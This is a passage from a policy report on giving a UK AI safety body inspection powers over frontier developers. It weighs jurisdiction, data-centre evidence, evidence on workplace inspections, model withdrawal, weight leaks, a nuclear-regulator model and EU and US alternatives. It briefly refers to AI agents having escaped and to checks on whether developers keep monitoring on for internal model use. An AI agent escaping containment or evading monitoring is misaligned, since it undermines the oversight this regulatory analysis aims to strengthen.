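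The parent company in California would hold most of the evidence. Whether it "carries on business" in Britain could be disputed, because KBR, Inc owned British subsidiaries without doing business there itself. A developer could have one subsidiary employ its London staff and another, perhaps in Dublin, sign contracts with British customers. The parent would then argue that it did nothing in Britain. Section 44B extends abroad only the CMA's power to demand documents and information, not its power to interview people. If the engineer who runs the monitoring system works in San Francisco, the regulator might be able to interview him only if he agrees.

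The London office is more useful for checking claims about internal deployment. If the company says all its staff use Model A with monitoring on, the inspector can check the sessions that London staff have run. A single unmonitored session would disprove the claim, but finding none in London would be weak evidence about staff in San Francisco.

### A foreign developer in a British data centre

A foreign developer that rents chips in a British data centre may have no staff or office in Britain. The inspector can reach the machines, but may find nobody who knows what the machines are running. The data centre operator occupies the premises, so the inspector would serve her notices on the operator and ask its staff to let her in.

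Several companies may be involved in running a model in one building. At Loughton, Nscale was to run the site and Microsoft was to use it to provide cloud services, so a developer using those services would have been Microsoft's customer rather than Nscale's. Each of the three companies would have held different evidence.

| Who | What they could produce | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the building | Electricity readings, visitor logs, deliveries of equipment, the tenant's contract | Who rents the chips from the tenant |
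| Cloud company | Chip-hours, dates, payments, the customer's identity | What the customer computed |
| Developer | Training code, checkpoints, declared purpose | Little, but it may be beyond the regulator's reach |

The developer cannot easily alter the operator's evidence. The inspector could also use most of the physical checks on compute described earlier, because the chips are at the site she is inspecting.

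The inspector would learn much less from the files. The developer may have encrypted its storage and kept the keys abroad, and it could delete the data remotely once it heard about the visit. She could order the cloud company to copy the storage before that happened, but she might not be able to read the copy without the keys. Seizing the servers could disrupt the cloud company's other customers.

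This case therefore calls for operators and cloud companies to be required to report their large customers, record which chips each one used, and preserve data on request. Operators with a building in Britain cannot move it when they receive a notice, so they are much easier to regulate than a developer with only a website here.

### Whether cooperation could fill the gaps

A British regulator could ask a foreign one to collect the evidence. The 2024 Act allows requests in the other direction. According to Ashurst, an overseas regulator with a similar function can ask the CMA to use its statutory powers on that regulator's behalf. The request must fall under a qualifying cooperation arrangement or have a minister's approval, and the CMA can refuse it.

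Such arrangements take a long time to set up, even between old allies. In 2020 the CMA signed a memorandum with the competition authorities of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The memorandum came with a model agreement for helping with each other's investigations, but none of the authorities had signed an agreement based on it by the time of the carmakers' case.

An AI regulator would face a more basic problem, because a foreign regulator can help only if it has the necessary powers itself. California receives summaries from developers but has no inspectors. Mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases, so it could help with a suspected fraud but not with a routine check of Model A's compute. The European Commission is a better prospect, since it can demand documents from developers under the EU's AI Act and may share confidential information with foreign regulators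 that have agreed to protect it.

In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Joint testing spreads expertise and spares developers from repeating tests, but it requires the developers' consent and covers the model, not the company's records. It also depends on both governments, as the interruption in September 2026 showed.

British medicines regulators have gone further by inspecting foreign factories that make drugs for the British market. The factories let the inspectors in because they want to sell in Britain. Britain and the United States also accept many of each other's factory inspections. A similar system for AI would need either an American inspectorate that Britain could rely on, or a British rule that developers may sell a model in Britain only if they open their records abroad to inspection. Under such a rule, a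 developer could refuse the inspection and withhold the model from Britain.

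## Whether an AI safety body should be given these powers

On 18 November 2026 a committee of MPs called for new laws on frontier AI. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC he opposed making independent testing of frontier models a legal duty. British ministers fear that developers would respond to new rules by keeping their models out of the country. Most arguments on both sides also apply to inspection powers.

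### The ten gaps that MPs found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees opened the inquiry by explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them, and AISI appeared last with senior officials.

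The committee starts its argument with economic growth, citing estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that escaped agents have damaged trust. This assumes that distrust is holding adoption back, but the cause could equally be cost or a shortage of skills.

The committee's account of AISI is more persuasive. Voluntary cooperation made the institute's work possible, but it does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act when AISI disagrees with its safety assessment of a model. The committee lists ten gaps, and an inspection power would help with some much more than others.

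| Gap identified by the committee | What an inspection power would add |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Nothing, since Parliament has to set the standard first |
| No statutory power to get access to models | A way to examine a model at the developer's premises |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Access to the records behind the claims |
| Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | A check that developers follow the controls, once they exist |
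| No duty to prove safety before release | A check on the proof, but no duty to produce it |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A chance of finding incidents that a developer did not report |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Evidence to justify using such a power |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Very little once the weights are public |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Evidence for victims, if the law lets them see it |
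| Weak protection for whistleblowers | A legal reason for staff to speak, but no protection |

The committee was right to treat verifying safety claims and getting access to models as separate matters, because testing Model A would not show whether the company's staff keep monitoring on when they use it.

The committee thinks five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would matter most to an inspector. It would be as adaptable as the general duty in the 1974 Act, but so broad that an inspector could ask for almost anything.

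The Joint Committee on Human Rights adds in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. But it also complains that nobody coordinates the many regulators that deal with AI, and a new inspectorate would add another.

### The case for inspection

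The argument for giving an AI safety body these powers has four premises:

1. Important decisions depend on what developers say about safety.
2. Developers have reasons to make their systems look safer than they are.
3. A developer that chooses which documents to send can leave out the ones that matter.
4. Developers behave more carefully if inspectors might visit.

The government relies on developers' statements. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs on 30 November, AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far AI would go in building better AI. Much of the evidence that could reduce that uncertainty is in companies' own records. In the same exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Accurate information about the next models would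 help the government decide, for example, how quickly hospitals must replace old software. The information would be more useful if the government could also stop a dangerous model, which it has no general power to do.

The second premise can hold even if developers are honest, because a team that reports a fault may delay its own product while a rival's goes on sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the company or by vendors it has selected. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published embarrassing facts that nobody could have forced them to disclose, but they did so when a bad figure did some damage to their reputation and brought no fine. If Parliament attached penalties to those figures, companies would have more reason to hide them. Regulation could therefore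 reduce voluntary disclosure and make inspection more necessary.

The premise about selective documents is the best supported. In the investigation of OpenAI's agents described earlier, the company's first batch of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, although there is no sign that it meant to mislead. OpenAI supplied most of the rest without being compelled.

### Do inspections change behaviour?

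Regulators tend to inspect workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces were more dangerous to begin with, so simply comparing them with uninspected ones can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected, which let researchers avoid this problem.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. The firms were in industries with many injuries, and the data ran from 1996 to 2006. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims and calculated

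effect = change at inspected firms − change at comparison firms

Comparing the change in injuries at inspected firms with the change at the others removes any trend common to both, such as a fall in injuries because machines were getting safer. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

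The two figures are some evidence that the inspected firms did not merely discourage their workers from claiming. If the number of claims fell by 9.4% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost per claim fell by about 18%. Suppressing only minor claims would have raised that average. The cost estimate is imprecise, though, so this evidence is modest.

Although the regulator chose the inspections at random, the study's comparison group was not random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn, so they matched firms by characteristics such as industry and region. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, and the department rated the causal evidence "moderate".

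*A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) describes the same researchers' plan for a later, much larger study. It covered about 29,000 workplaces eligible for a federal programme that assigned inspections at random, so they could compare inspected and uninspected workplaces from the same draw. They reported in 2023 that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 9% over the following five years.

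This is good evidence that visits make factories safer. But the premise is about the chance of a visit, and the Californian study did not measure the effect of that. The comparison firms also knew that an inspector might come. If that knowledge made every firm more careful, the difference between the two groups would not show it.

An AI inspectorate would also differ from California's in its numbers. It could visit every frontier developer each year, so a developer would be unsure only about the date and about which records the inspectors would want. What would deter a false statement is the chance that the inspectors see through it. In the simplest model, a company that cares only about money tells the truth if

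q × F > g

where q is the chance that inspectors detect the falsehood, F the penalty and g the gain from getting away with it. Suppose that hiding a training run is worth £50 million and the penalty is £200 million. Inspectors would have to catch more than one such lie in four. Whether they could depends on the technical methods described earlier, most of which researchers have tried only on a small scale.

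The Californian result probably applies best to hazards caused by carelessness. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw gets it guarded, and might also get a developer to fix a monitor that misses half of a model's traffic. But researchers could count injuries, whereas serious AI incidents are too rare for anyone to measure a 9% fall in them. An AI inspectorate would have to judge itself by weaker measures, such as the share of internal use that developers monitor.

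### Whether developers would withhold their models

In *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Constantin (2026) reports the business secretary's argument that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and that Britain might lose access to their models if it legislated alone. He thought having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reports his worry that losing access would leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

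The best data on this come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose figures Smith cited against the AI agent clause. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, a total of 68 cases, and GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of those cases mainly to regulation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take such delays into account when designing AI rules.

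Reynolds's fear therefore has some basis, but the details of the delays weaken it. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Delays have become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies held back no publicly released model from either market. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its treatment of training on personal data, which can leave a company unsure whether its product is legal. An inspection power creates no such doubt, and a company does not have to wait for an inspector's approval before it releases a model. A duty to pass a test before release, which Reynolds rejected, would be much more likely to cause delay.

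The study cannot settle the question, because none of the 375 releases was subject to routine inspection. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data end before the Act's rules on these models became enforceable.

Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw the widely available Claude Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) concludes that a government can lose access to a hosted model at any time and without notice. Staying unregulated therefore does not guarantee access, but regulating could still be risky, since the US government might react badly to British inspectors in an American company's offices.

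*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, accepts that companies may leave the UK market if they face requirements they do not already meet elsewhere. It recommends that the UK stay close to existing international commitments and the EU's rules. An inspectorate that checked figures developers already have to prepare for the EU would give them little extra reason to leave.

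How easily a developer could avoid inspection also depends on what brings it within the law. If Parliament made inspection a condition of selling a model in Britain, a developer could avoid it by not selling there. If the law applied instead to companies with offices or computers in Britain, a developer could avoid it by moving researchers abroad, but not by withholding a model. Moving would be hard for Google DeepMind, which has many staff in Britain, but a developer with a small sales office could do it in a month.

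### Leaks of weights and secrets

If inspectors can copy a model's weights, the copies could be lost or stolen. In 2007 the UK tax authority posted two discs containing the details of 25 million people, and nobody ever found the discs. A rival or a foreign state would pay far more for a frontier model's weights than for those records, and might try to recruit an inspector or break into the regulator's network.

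Requiring inspectors to examine weights on the developer's machines would remove most of the risk of theft. A few vetted inspectors would add little to the risk already posed by the developer's employees and contractors.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, since an inspector will remember what she has seen. She may learn which training method worked and take a job with a competitor two years later. The 1974 Act makes it an offence for inspectors to disclose what they learn, except for certain purposes, but it would be hard to prove that a former inspector had steered her new employer away from a failed experiment. A law could bar inspectors from working for developers for a period after they leave. The regulator would then have to pay them more, or accept that some good candidates would refuse the job.

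### AISI as an enforcer

Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its access is worth protecting because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report, its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

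During a voluntary test, a developer's engineer can tell AISI about a weakness and ask for help with it. If AISI could fine the developer, the developer's lawyers would want to approve what the engineer said. AISI might then lose the conversations from which it learns what records to demand under its new powers.

Parliament could avoid this by creating a separate inspectorate, much as the UK separates its air accident investigators from the Civil Aviation Authority, which enforces the rules. An AI law could also stop AISI from passing on what developers tell it in voluntary tests, unless there is an urgent danger to the public. But the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and the inspectors would be cut off from some of the government's best information. A foreign developer might also see little difference between two bodies that both belong to the British state.

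Voluntary access is not secure, as the interruptions of September 2026 showed. Developers or the White House can already suspend it, so the added risk of granting these powers is that doing so might annoy them into suspending it sooner.

### Staff, money and the ONR model

Business Quarter reports that MI6's chief, Blaise Metreweli, put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and AISI's funding at £80 million, a ratio of more than 25,000 to one. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than AI companies, but its current staff cannot both test models for the government and inspect every developer.

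Nuclear regulation is the best British example of how a state can keep up with a small, secretive and highly technical industry. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Many require the operator to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for a given purpose, with the details left to the operator. ONR's inspectors judge whether the arrangements are good enough, then visit to see whether staff follow them.

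Several of the conditions would suit an AI developer with little change:

- The operator must keep records that demonstrate its compliance, normally for 30 years.
- It must report and investigate incidents on the site.
- It must produce a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that its plant is safe.
- It must control any modification that could affect safety, and may need ONR's agreement first.
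- It must shut down a plant or process if ONR tells it to.

For AI, a modification might mean a company giving a new model permission to change its code. The developer would have to explain in advance why this was safe, instead of inspectors having to show that something was wrong. Inspectors could then compare the explanation with the logs.

ONR assigns inspectors to particular sites, so they get to know the plant and the people who run it. They can call on specialists within ONR in areas such as reactor physics, structural engineering and cyber security, and ONR's staff hold security clearances. In 2024 a court fined Sellafield, the nuclear waste site in Cumbria, £332,500 after ONR prosecuted it for IT security failures between 2019 and 2023. Sellafield had not followed its own approved security plan, which required annual checks of its systems. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited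 the weaknesses. An AI inspectorate would want to catch similar failures earlier.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) employs around 700 people and in the mid-2020s spent roughly £100 million a year. It recovers nearly all of this by charging the nuclear industry for its work. A company can decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes, but a nuclear operator cannot withhold payment from ONR for that reason.

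ONR has about 20 staff for each of its roughly three dozen licensed sites, and each person costs about £143,000 a year including overheads. At the same ratio, overseeing six frontier AI developers would take roughly 120 people and £17 million a year. If AI specialists cost twice as much, the total would be about £34 million, which is less than half of AISI's budget and a small sum for the companies. It would be much harder to recruit 120 people who can read training logs than to fund their posts.

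The nuclear model also has serious weaknesses as a guide to AI. Engineers have run reactors for seventy years and broadly agree on what makes one safe, but nobody can yet write an equally convincing safety case for a frontier model. AI developers could also move their work abroad to avoid strict regulation, which the operator of a power station cannot do. ONR's caution also adds to costs. In 2025 a government taskforce found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power, and partly blamed regulation. Similar caution over AI could delay a model's approval until it was obsolete.

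The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gets most of its influence from licensing, because an operator needs its continuing agreement to stay in business. If Parliament gave an AI body ONR's right of entry without its licensing power, the AI body's inspectors would have far less influence than ONR's.

### Powers that stop short of entry

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It first asks the developer for documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to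 restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models include no right to enter premises. But the AI Act requires developers to document the compute they used to train a model and how long training took, a duty that Britain lacks. If Model A were on sale in the EU, the Commission could demand the record behind the figure of 816,000 chip-hours and fine the company for supplying misleading information, but it could not go in and count the chips. It would also have much less to check the monitoring claim against, because the EU has few rules on models that stay inside the company.

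The United States has so far relied on outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by 31 December under an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. The commitments are voluntary, so an auditor who is refused a log has no legal power to demand it.

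The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a bill in Congress under which a federal agency would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers for critical safety incidents. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would face a civil penalty of $1 million for each violation. Licensing should keep out incompetent auditors, but the penalty is small for large AI companies. Critics in the industry already object that the audits would endanger trade secrets, so using independent auditors instead of government inspectors would not avoid that objection.

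| Arrangement | Who decides what the outsider sees | Can the developer lawfully refuse? | Entry to premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary tests | The developer, by agreement | Yes | By invitation |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Mostly the developer | Yes | By invitation |
| European Commission | The Commission | No | No right |
| ONR-style inspectorate | The inspector | No | Yes |

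Burnham suggested on 30 November that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". They could get a better view than either the Commission or an occasional inspector, because they would see ordinary work every day. But if the company chose the experts and could dismiss them, the arrangement could become no different from a hired audit.

Under British financial law, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to commission a report from an outside expert it has approved, or can appoint the expert itself, and the bank pays either way. An AI law could copy this power to have outside engineers trace Model A's missing chip-hours, so the government would not have to employ them all permanently. The engineers would depend on the company to let them in and give them the right logs, so the regulator would still need its own power to enter and obtain the logs if the company refused.
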